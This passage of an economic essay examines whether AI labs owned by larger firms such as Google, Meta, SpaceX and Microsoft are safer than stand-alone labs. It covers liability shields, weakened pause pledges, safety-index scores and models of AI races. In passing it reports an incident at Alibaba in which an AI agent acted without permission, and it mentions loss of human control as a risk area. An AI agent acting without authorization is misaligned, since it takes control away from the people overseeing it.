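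The increase was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress, and where top executives' pay gained most from big swings in the share price. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the groups differed in other ways too. But if the result on pay is right, it matters for SpaceX. Elon Musk holds an award of 302 million shares that he keeps only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values between about $1 trillion and $6.6 trillion and builds enormous data centres in space. The award pays a great deal for spectacular success but nothing extra for avoiding a disaster. Musk's existing shares do give him a reason to avoid one, since it would make them worth less.

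The study is good evidence that parents care about what they can lose, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to AI. Other rules still limited how plants could dispose of waste, and Superfund made it fairly predictable that someone would have to pay for a polluted site. A lab's owners are much less certain that any court will make them pay for an unsafe model. Giving them more legal protection might therefore change less than it did for the plants, because the owners already have less to fear.

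### When a scandal reaches the other divisions

A parent may also worry about a lab's mistakes because customers and governments can punish the parent's other businesses without going to court. This is the Gucci problem from the theory of internal capital markets, in which one careless division damages a name that other divisions depend on.

In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance, since it already had a chatbot model called LaMDA. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told them Google was moving more carefully than a start-up because wrong answers could do much more damage to its reputation. Two months later Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, which it opened to the public in March 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, and Alphabet lost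 about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors may have been worried less about the error than about Google falling behind.

Google probably changed course because waiting had become dangerous too. It had as much to lose in February as in December, so the size of its main business can't explain the change. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a parent's main business is worth 1,000. Releasing a chatbot early would earn 1 but carry a 2% chance of a scandal that costs a tenth of the main business, an expected loss of 2. The parent waits, while a start-up with no other business to protect would release. Then a rival's chatbot becomes popular, and waiting now carries a 10% chance of losing a fifth of the main business, an expected loss of 20. The parent now hurries, and has a stronger reason to than the start-up ever had. A valuable business elsewhere in the group makes a parent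 careful only while the lab's mistakes threaten that business more than rivals do.

The Grok scandals are a more recent test. In early 2026, European authorities were investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualized fake images of real women and children. X said in January that it had taken steps to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. SpaceX bought xAI a few weeks later.

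SpaceX's other businesses show no obvious damage so far. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 92% higher than a year earlier, and all three segments grew sharply, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Sales might have grown faster without the scandals, but any loss was too small to stand out.

The direct legal costs also look manageable. In August, MLex reported that SpaceX had set aside $354 million for lawsuits it expected to lose or settle (*SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). That is less than 5% of one quarter's revenue, and the images account for only part of it. SpaceX also faces disputes over privacy, patents and content moderation (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026).

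SpaceX may be unusually well placed to survive a scandal at its lab. Starlink and Grok have different names, and many Starlink customers can't get fast internet any other way. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) noted that the rocket business still had few credible competitors. An airline or a space agency that dislikes Grok can't easily take its business elsewhere. Google and Microsoft compete more closely with each other and with Amazon in cloud computing, so they have more reason to worry about losing customers.

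Governments are harder to ignore than customers. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's financial assets in the country because of alleged violations of Brazilian law by X. At the time, SpaceX's only link to X was Musk. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that this could happen again. Covering an earlier draft, The Jerusalem Post said it was unclear whether a government angry about Grok's images could shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI.

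In principle, the American government has even more power over SpaceX. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025, roughly $3.7 billion, which was more than the AI segment earned. They can bar a supplier that breaks their rules. But SpaceX flew 11 of that year's 12 medium and heavy national security launches, and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. The government would have trouble barring SpaceX without grounding its own astronauts, so the threat is weaker than one would expect from the revenue alone.

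### Can claims against xAI reach SpaceX?

Whether a lawsuit threatens a parent's wealth depends first on which company runs the lab. Google offers its Gemini models and sells its advertising through the same company, so someone who sues Google over Gemini is suing the company that earns the advertising revenue. Meta also releases its models itself. Limited liability therefore does little to protect either firm's advertising profits from claims over AI.

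xAI is different because Musk kept it as a separate company, wholly owned by SpaceX. He used a *triangular merger*, in which the company being bought merges with a subsidiary of the buyer instead of the buyer itself. xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities stayed with xAI. Reuters concluded that the structure protects SpaceX from any legal liability from xAI, which is probably too strong. A lawyer it quoted, Gary Simon, said more carefully that a target's earlier liabilities don't necessarily become the parent's. SpaceX's own prospectus warns that the businesses it buys may bring unexpected obligations, including litigation, that could lead to material losses. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, so this is not a forecast, but SpaceX evidently doesn't treat the protection as complete.

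Limited liability is also useful to SpaceX only if it would let xAI go bankrupt. Investors seem to have doubted that it would. xAI's bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before the merger to 113.5 cents just after it, although the deal did not make SpaceX responsible for repaying them. In March, SpaceX borrowed money to pay off xAI's debts anyway. It would presumably also pay a court judgment against xAI to keep a lab it values at far more than the judgment. Limited liability would matter after a disaster so large that xAI was no longer worth saving, which is the kind of disaster a parent most needs a reason to prevent.

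People suing over chatbots have sometimes sued the lab's parent company as well as the lab. Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* that, before the merger, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over fake images of her and California's attorney general demanded that the company stop producing such material. By May, SpaceX was a defendant in several class actions, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. A parent named in a lawsuit has to defend itself or settle, even if it isn't liable.

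A company can be sued over a lab's chatbot even if it doesn't own the lab. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot that her teenage son had been using before he killed himself. She also sued Google, which had hired the maker's founders and licensed its technology. A judge refused in 2025 to dismiss the claims against Google, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In December 2025, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions and that Microsoft had approved the model's release. Both suits accuse the richer company of its own wrongdoing, so these claims don't depend on piercing the corporate veil.

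Under *Bestfoods*, a parent company isn't liable for approving a subsidiary's budgets and setting general policies, but it may be liable if it takes over the decisions that lead to pollution. If courts reason similarly about AI, a parent that sets a lab's budget and financial targets will face less legal risk than one that reviews test results and decides whether a model is ready. In Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein's theory, an owner's advantage over a bank is that it can step in and order repairs, but the law may discourage it from doing so. *Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution law, however, and a court might not excuse a parent that kept its distance and ignored obvious dangers.

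Governments can reduce the judgment-proof problem by requiring anyone who does something dangerous to own enough to pay for the harm, or to carry insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds drawbacks in both. An asset requirement can shut out small firms whose work would be worth the risk, and in AI it would favour labs with rich parents. Insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can see what precautions they take and charge accordingly, but less careful if insurers can't. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers far more easily than whether a lab has tested a model well. For a catastrophe larger than any company or insurer could pay for, neither requirement would make the lab or its parent take the full harm into account.

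## What has happened to safety commitments at labs inside larger firms?

Labs inside larger firms have weakened or broken many of their safety commitments since 2023. Stand-alone labs have done the same, so it is hard to tell how much the parent companies are to blame.

Many of the commitments date from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish a *safety framework* before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a lab names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets out what it will do if a model has them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't bring its risks below their own limits.

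### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework a few days before the Seoul summit and had revised it three times by April 2026. In the first version, the lab wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the second, it wrote only that it "may" do so. The two latest versions contain no such commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year.

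Other parts of the framework became stricter. The April 2026 version added lower thresholds, which require Google to assess some risks earlier, and stronger protection against employees or well-funded outsiders who might steal a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, called the new version a meaningful improvement. But the reviewer complained that Google doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. The new version also refers to "Google" where earlier ones referred to "Google DeepMind". This change could strengthen the promise, since the parent controls the money, or it could mean that the lab has less say.

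Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets Google conclude that releasing a model adds little risk of misuse if rivals' public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every lab reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

Google was also late with a safety report. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one, although it had promised such reports in a 2023 agreement with the White House. It published a six-page summary about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but it had opened the model to all users of its chatbot within days. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Alphabet made a profit of $34.5 billion in the quarter of the release,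 so a shortage of money can't explain the delay. A tight release schedule seems more likely. A few weeks after Google's release, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model advanced enough to need one.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on terms that barred military and surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google's part in Maven was worth less than $10 million, so the pledge cost it little revenue at first. By the end of 2022, Google's cloud business had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon contract. On 4 February 2025, the same day it published the second version of its safety framework, Google removed the pledge, citing a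 "complex geopolitical landscape". In April 2026, about 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked the chief executive not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon. Within days, the Pentagon had a deal to use Gemini on its classified networks.

When a lab's parent has a cloud business, a pledge like this costs that business sales, which gives the parent an extra reason to drop it. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no such business, also went from banning military uses to seeking military customers, as did Meta. Google's cloud business may have added to the pressure, but labs evidently drop such commitments without it.

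The lab's published research is a more encouraging sign for safety work inside a parent company. The Future of Life Institute counted 40 publications by Google DeepMind on reducing extreme risks between 2023 and May 2026, compared with 46 by Anthropic and 28 by OpenAI. Google DeepMind's yearly total fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 7 to 20. Such a decline might fit Seru's study of mergers, but it came about a decade after Google bought DeepMind, and the lab's pace picked up in 2026, with 7 papers in the first five months.

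Google was more cautious with its next generation of models. On 30 September 2026 it announced that, for the time being, it would release Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October it published a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages and covers outside testing, misuse and loss of human control. The report gives outsiders far more to check than the six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though its length does not guarantee its quality.

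Holding back a model reduces sales, and a rich parent company should find that kind of safety spending easiest to afford. Yet Anthropic, which has no parent company, had restricted access to its Mythos model months earlier. Google's caution also didn't slow it down for long. Four weeks after the Argon announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as the company's strongest. At that pace, a safety team has to start on the next model almost as soon as it finishes the last one.

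### Meta

In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI. Safety staff who work alongside product engineers may notice problems sooner. But if Holmström and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured work applies here, the safety staff will also spend more time on launches, because the product group's managers now judge their work.

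Review by Meta's headquarters, in theory a second check on the company's AI lab, did not prevent internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Reuters revealed the rules in August 2025. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

Meta published its first AI safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and replaced it in April 2026. The new version is the first to cover loss of human control. Meta also promises a report on the risks of each major model and a description of how the model should behave. The chief AI officer has to approve each release, which makes it clear who is responsible but leaves the decision with the person who leads Meta's AI work. The framework sets no passing score for tests of chemical and biological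 dangers.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the safety index between December 2025 and July 2026, largely because of these changes. The index's reviewers also noticed a change of attitude after Meta reorganized its AI leadership. The rise in rank overstates the improvement, since Meta's overall grade only went from D to D+ and xAI, which had been fourth, fell behind Meta. The reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing the company.

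### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI was already missing its commitments before SpaceX bought it. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. The revised version came out on 20 August, about three months late. In July xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it also supplied in August.

xAI's finished framework is unusually specific in places. It defines a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and it sets numerical limits for some test results. But it doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model, and it allows a release if the expected benefits outweigh the risks found in testing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the limits "effectively non-binding".

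The best-known Grok scandals also date from before the merger. In May 2025 the chatbot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. In July it praised Hitler. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to make the sexualized images of women and children that led to the investigations in Europe.

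xAI had very few people to prevent any of this. The Washington Post reported that its safety team had only two or three members for much of 2025. According to CNN, three senior staff who worked on safety or on the model's behaviour left in the weeks before the image scandal. xAI's high borrowing costs might suggest that it was too poor to hire more. But a few dozen safety researchers would have cost a tiny fraction of what it was spending on equipment. Elon Musk's dislike of restrictions on what Grok can say is a more likely explanation.

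Selling to the government didn't impose much discipline either, although large government contracts seemed to protect workers in Caskey and Ozel's study. In January 2026, with the image scandal still in the news, the American defence secretary announced that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and soon paid off the lab's debts, but there is no public sign so far that the money has made xAI more careful. Safety should have begun to improve if a shortage of money had been holding it back. The Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team when it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition of its safety index. However, four months is a short time to build a team, and xAI may be doing safety work that outsiders can't see.

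### Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba

Outsiders have paid less attention to the AI units of Microsoft and Amazon, which the Future of Life Institute does not grade. Both companies have published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes them among the twelve it compares. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Amazon promised not to deploy models above its danger thresholds without suitable safeguards. These promises resemble the ones that other labs have since weakened, but neither company is known to have had a model that seriously tested them.

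Microsoft has had at least one clear lapse. In 2024 it confirmed to The New York Times that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft had the money to wait for the board, but Bing was far behind Google's search engine.

Alibaba has not published a safety framework. It has signed a set of general commitments drawn up by a Chinese state research institute, but Chinese law probably influences its conduct more. The law requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though these rules have little to do with catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba some credit for disclosing how its models misbehave and for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

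### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made the most precise safety commitment of any major lab. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never given it close to 20%. OpenAI had money, since Microsoft had recently agreed to invest billions of dollars in it, but its product teams wanted the same chips. OpenAI seems to have followed the rule of funding capability first.

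Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it might have meant less than it seemed to. It covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so the promised amount was fixed and would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as that total grew.

No lab inside a larger firm is known to have made a promise like this one, so there is no comparable promise to judge Google or Meta against. That doesn't mean that they treated their safety teams any better, because no one can show that a lab fell short of an amount it never stated.

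Anthropic's best-known commitment, made in its first safety policy in 2023, was to stop training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do and that taking strong precautions alone could be counterproductive. It now commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

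The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and have an outside party check about once a year that it has followed its procedures. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with less careful rivals, its board and a separate trust that guards its mission both have to approve. But one of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

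Anthropic kept one commitment that cost it a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, and the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Google could have afforded such a loss far more easily, but according to the Future of Life Institute it did not publicly seek firm guarantees on these uses from the Pentagon. The institute's reviewers also objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran.

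### The weakened pause pledges

By mid-2026, four leading labs had weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. Only two of the four belong to larger firms.

| Lab | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold (2024) | No commitment to a hold (since September 2025) |
| Meta | Stop developing a model at the highest risk level (2025) | Continue with safeguards (April 2026) |
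| OpenAI | Deploy only models with medium risk or less after safeguards (2023) | Halt development at the highest risk level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly relax its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without them (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Pause when safety measures fall behind (2023) | Delay only while it has a significant lead (February 2026) |

Google DeepMind softened its wording first, in February 2025, but OpenAI followed within three months. With only four labs, the order could easily be due to chance. The labs could also have imitated each other, since each one that weakened its pledge gave the others a reason to do the same.

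Competition explains the pattern better than a shortage of money does. Suppose a three-month pause costs a lab 5 in wages and rent, plus 20 in customers who switch permanently to a rival. A rich parent company can cover both losses, but the lab will still have lost the customers. If every lab paused together, each would avoid most of that loss of customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support a joint pause under certain conditions, but none offered to pause first.

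None of the four labs is known to have stopped developing a model because of its old promises, so nobody knows whether they would have kept those promises when it mattered. But the retreat from them seems inconsistent with the Seoul commitments, in which all four labs promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control.

### How the safety index grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most useful attempt to compare the labs by a common standard. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). An area's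 score is the average of the experts' grades, and a company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades secret, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Small differences in overall scores mean little, because if all seven experts graded an area, one of them could raise a company's overall score by 0.02 by changing a single grade from D to C. That is more than the difference between Alibaba and Z.ai, a Chinese lab formerly called Zhipu AI.

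The experts also relied mostly on what the companies had published, which the institute can't verify, so a lab that publishes good documents will score better than one that does good work without publicizing it. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned on the dangers of AI and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, a French lab that came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

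The index has a more specific weakness for comparing types of owner, because one indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have structures meant to do this, while a division of an ordinary listed company can hardly have one. A lab can therefore lose points on that indicator simply for having a parent company, whatever it does about safety.

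### What the scores show about ownership

The table compares the Summer 2026 scores with those from a year earlier, which come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Inside a larger firm? | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 |
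| Z.ai | No | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Yes | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | Since February 2026 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No, but funded by a hedge fund early on | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.33 |

In 2026 the four labs inside larger firms averaged 1.21 and the other five averaged 1.32. The gap of 0.11 is tiny on a scale that runs to 4.3, and a gap at least that large would be likely even if ownership had nothing to do with safety. Of the 126 ways to pick four labs out of the nine, 110 produce one.

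The result also depends on how one classifies the hard cases, as the next table shows.

| Labs compared | Average inside larger firms | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, as owned in June 2026 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| All nine, with DeepSeek counted as subsidized | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| All nine, with xAI counted as stand-alone | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| American-owned labs only | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Chinese labs only | 0.87 | 0.68 |

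Neither moving DeepSeek nor moving xAI to the other group is obviously wrong, but the two changes give different results. Moving DeepSeek makes labs inside larger firms look clearly worse, with a gap of 0.47, although 53 of the 126 possible groupings produce a gap at least that large. Moving xAI instead makes them look slightly better. There is a good case for moving xAI, because it had belonged to SpaceX for only four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

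Comparing labs from the same country doesn't settle the question either. The two American-owned labs without parents are well ahead of the three with parents, but this mostly compares Anthropic and OpenAI with xAI. Among the Chinese labs, the one with a parent does better than the average of the other two, but the order reverses if DeepSeek counts as subsidized (0.67 against 0.88).

### What else could explain the differences?

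A lab's leaders may matter more than its source of funding. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and they would probably have built a careful lab under many kinds of owner. DeepMind's founders were discussing the dangers of advanced AI before Google bought the company. Mistral, which has no parent company, came last, and its leaders have repeatedly played down those dangers.

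The effects of a parent company are harder to isolate when it has a controlling owner. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, xAI's parent, so each can impose his own views on the lab. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of its votes, but they let others run the company. Google DeepMind scores higher on safety than Meta and xAI, which could mean that professional managers are more careful, but could equally mean that DeepMind started out with more safety researchers.

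The leading labs also face safety questions that other labs can put off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest safety scores and have usually had the strongest models. A lab whose model can find thousands of security flaws has to decide what to do about it while governments and journalists watch. A lab that is a year behind can tell itself that more dangerous models are already available, and it may hurry to catch up. If this difference affects safety scores, a parent company that pays for a lab to reach the frontier could indirectly raise the lab's score, although the world might be no safer for having another lab there.

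The best test would compare the same lab before and after it gained a parent company, as Gilje and Wittry did with coal mines. Only xAI can be compared this way, and at first sight the result looks bad. Its score fell by 0.58 in a year, while the six other labs graded in both summers all improved, by an average of 0.18. In December 2025, two months before the merger, Fortune (2025) still had xAI in fourth place, so most of the fall seems to have come in the half-year when SpaceX bought it.

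But the image scandal and the departure of senior safety staff also happened in that half-year, before the merger. The institute had added two indicators to the 2026 edition, on serious incidents and on military use, and Grok did badly on serious incidents. Musk ran xAI both before and after the merger, so the deal changed where the lab's money came from but not who made its decisions.

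## Does a parent's money speed up the AI race?

SpaceX's money may matter as much to xAI's rivals as it does to xAI. The rivals have to decide how fast to develop their own models, knowing that xAI will probably still be competing next year however much money it loses this year. Nobody has measured how AI labs respond to a rival with a rich parent, so the evidence comes from research on ordinary competition, several mathematical models of AI races, and an experiment in which people played a simple race game.

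### Competing against deep pockets

Outside investors often make further funding conditional on a firm's good results, which gives its managers a reason to work hard. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) showed that this condition also gives rivals a reason to hurt the firm's results, so that it loses funding.

Suppose investors will fund a lab's next model only if the lab earns 10 this year, and it is on course to earn 12 (the numbers are invented). A rival cuts its prices, which costs the rival 4 and the lab 3. The lab earns only 9, so its investors leave, and the rival later makes 15 from the customers the lab abandons. If a parent company would have funded the next model anyway, the price cut would have cost the rival 4 and gained it nothing, so the rival wouldn't have tried it.

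Investors can make the lab harder to drive out by loosening their funding conditions, but then its managers have less to fear from doing poor work. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract is a compromise between protecting the lab and disciplining its managers. A parent that covers every loss (the soft budget constraint) protects the lab much more than that contract does, so the lab is very hard to drive out but may be badly run.

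A lab funded by a parent company also has less need to rush out a model to impress investors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI, argues that firms' efforts to survive add to the pressure to race and further reduce their already inadequate care about rare disasters. A parent can relieve the lab of the struggle to survive, but the lab still faces competition from other developers.

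Some evidence suggests that money elsewhere in a group affects which firms enter a market. Boutin, Cestone and colleagues (2013), in *The deep-pocket effect of internal capital markets*, studied French business groups, which are sets of firms under common control. Fewer firms entered a manufacturing industry when the groups already in it held a lot of cash, and more entered when their own groups held a lot of cash. Both relationships were stronger where outside funding was hard to get. Boutin and colleagues also found that group cash affected whether new entrants were still in business three to five years later.

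These are correlations from French manufacturing, but they suggest that parents' money could raise or lower the number of AI labs. Alphabet's cash may discourage a start-up from building a large model, while Meta's cash allowed it to build several.

A parent's money can slow the race or speed it up. A lab that doesn't need revenue this year can delay a release. But the same money can keep a lab in a race it would otherwise have left, and it can buy more chips than rivals can afford, which may make those rivals hurry. Race models help show which effect is likely to be larger.

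### How far ahead is the leader?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the best-known models of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and extends it. Each lab has a *capability*, how fast it could develop powerful AI if it took no precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. It then chooses a level of *safety* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows the lab down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the lab with the highest score wins.

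The labs may also care who wins. In the model, *enmity* is how bad a lab considers a rival's victory relative to a disaster. At an enmity of 0.6, a lab considers losing 60% as bad as a disaster.

When the labs know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To see why, suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, enmity is 0.6, and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The runner-up could match the leader's score by choosing a safety of 0.2. Winning that way would be worth 0.2 to the runner-up, because it would have a 20% chance of avoiding disaster and enjoying a prize worth 1. Letting the leader win would also be worth 0.2, because the runner-up would get 40% of the prize's value with a 50% chance of no disaster. The runner-up is therefore just willing to lose. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up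 would cut its own safety and overtake.

In this model, what a parent's money does depends on which lab gets it. The next table continues the example.

| Use of the parent's money | Leader's advantage | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| The runner-up closes half the gap | 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The leader gains another 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 25% |
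| The third lab improves but stays third | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |

A parent's money makes the AI race safer if it goes to the leading lab and more dangerous if it goes to the runner-up. Even if the runner-up still loses, the leader cuts back on safety to stay ahead. A parent that keeps a distant third lab in business has no effect on the race as long as everyone knows the lab is too far behind to win.

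If it isn't yet clear who will lead, an extra lab does matter, because it will probably narrow the eventual gap between the top two. When capabilities are spread evenly over a range narrower than the enmity, the winner's average safety is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of labs, so going from two labs to three cuts it by a quarter.

Bova and colleagues also show that labs are more careful when they share the winnings. They study a *windfall clause*, a promise by every lab to give much of any enormous profit to good causes, which leaves less to compete for. Owning part of a rival could have a similar effect. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would recover some of its loss if Anthropic won. If the runner-up's enmity in the example fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the leader could raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.75 without being overtaken. A conglomerate might therefore improve safety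 more by investing in the leader than by funding a lab chasing it, although the investment would also help the leader go faster.

The model leaves out a good deal by assuming that each lab chooses its level of safety only once and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Under the second assumption, a careless lab in third place is harmless, but a real one could release something dangerous without ever leading.

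### How much safety is a month's delay worth?

The Armstrong model doesn't include time, so it can't represent a parent that is willing to wait. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safer a one-month delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster work leaves less time for safety research to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

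If the labs survive, each keeps some value whoever wins, and one of them also gets a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. Gan finds that a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the *hazard* by more than

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *k* is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, and *p* is the prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end. The monthly discount rate, *r*, measures how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. The hazard is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. When the hazard is small, cutting it by 1% lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

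The formula compares what one lab gains and loses by waiting a month. The lab loses *r* because its profits arrive later, and *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N* because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Its delay removes only one *N*th of the hazard that a delay by every lab would remove, because the other labs carry on. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for the lab only if a month's delay by every lab would reduce the hazard by more than *N* times the two losses combined.

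With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *k* at 0.075 and *p* at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. If a common rule slowed all the labs equally, none would fall behind, and they would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.25%. The White House accord of September 2026 contains no such rule.

Gan doesn't discuss parent companies. The next table extends the formula to them by changing one feature at a time. The formula assumes identical labs, so each row's change applies to every lab in the race.

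| Situation | *N* | *r* | *p* | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 3 | 0.25% | 0.50 | 8.25% |
| Perfectly patient money | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 7.5% |
| Impatient money | 3 | 1% | 0.50 | 10.5% |
| Winning also lifts the parent's other products | 3 | 0.25% | 0.75 | 12.0% |
| The parent has another business that is safe whoever wins | 3 | 0.25% | 0.33 | 5.75% |
| One lab has left the race | 2 | 0.25% | 0.60 | 5.0% |

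A parent that didn't mind waiting would lower the hurdle only from 8.25% to 7.5%, because most of the hurdle comes from the fear of losing the prize. But the baseline rate is already low, at 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. Before the merger, xAI was paying 12.5% a year on some of its debt, or roughly 1% a month. Replacing money at that rate with money at the baseline rate would lower the hurdle by 2.25 points.

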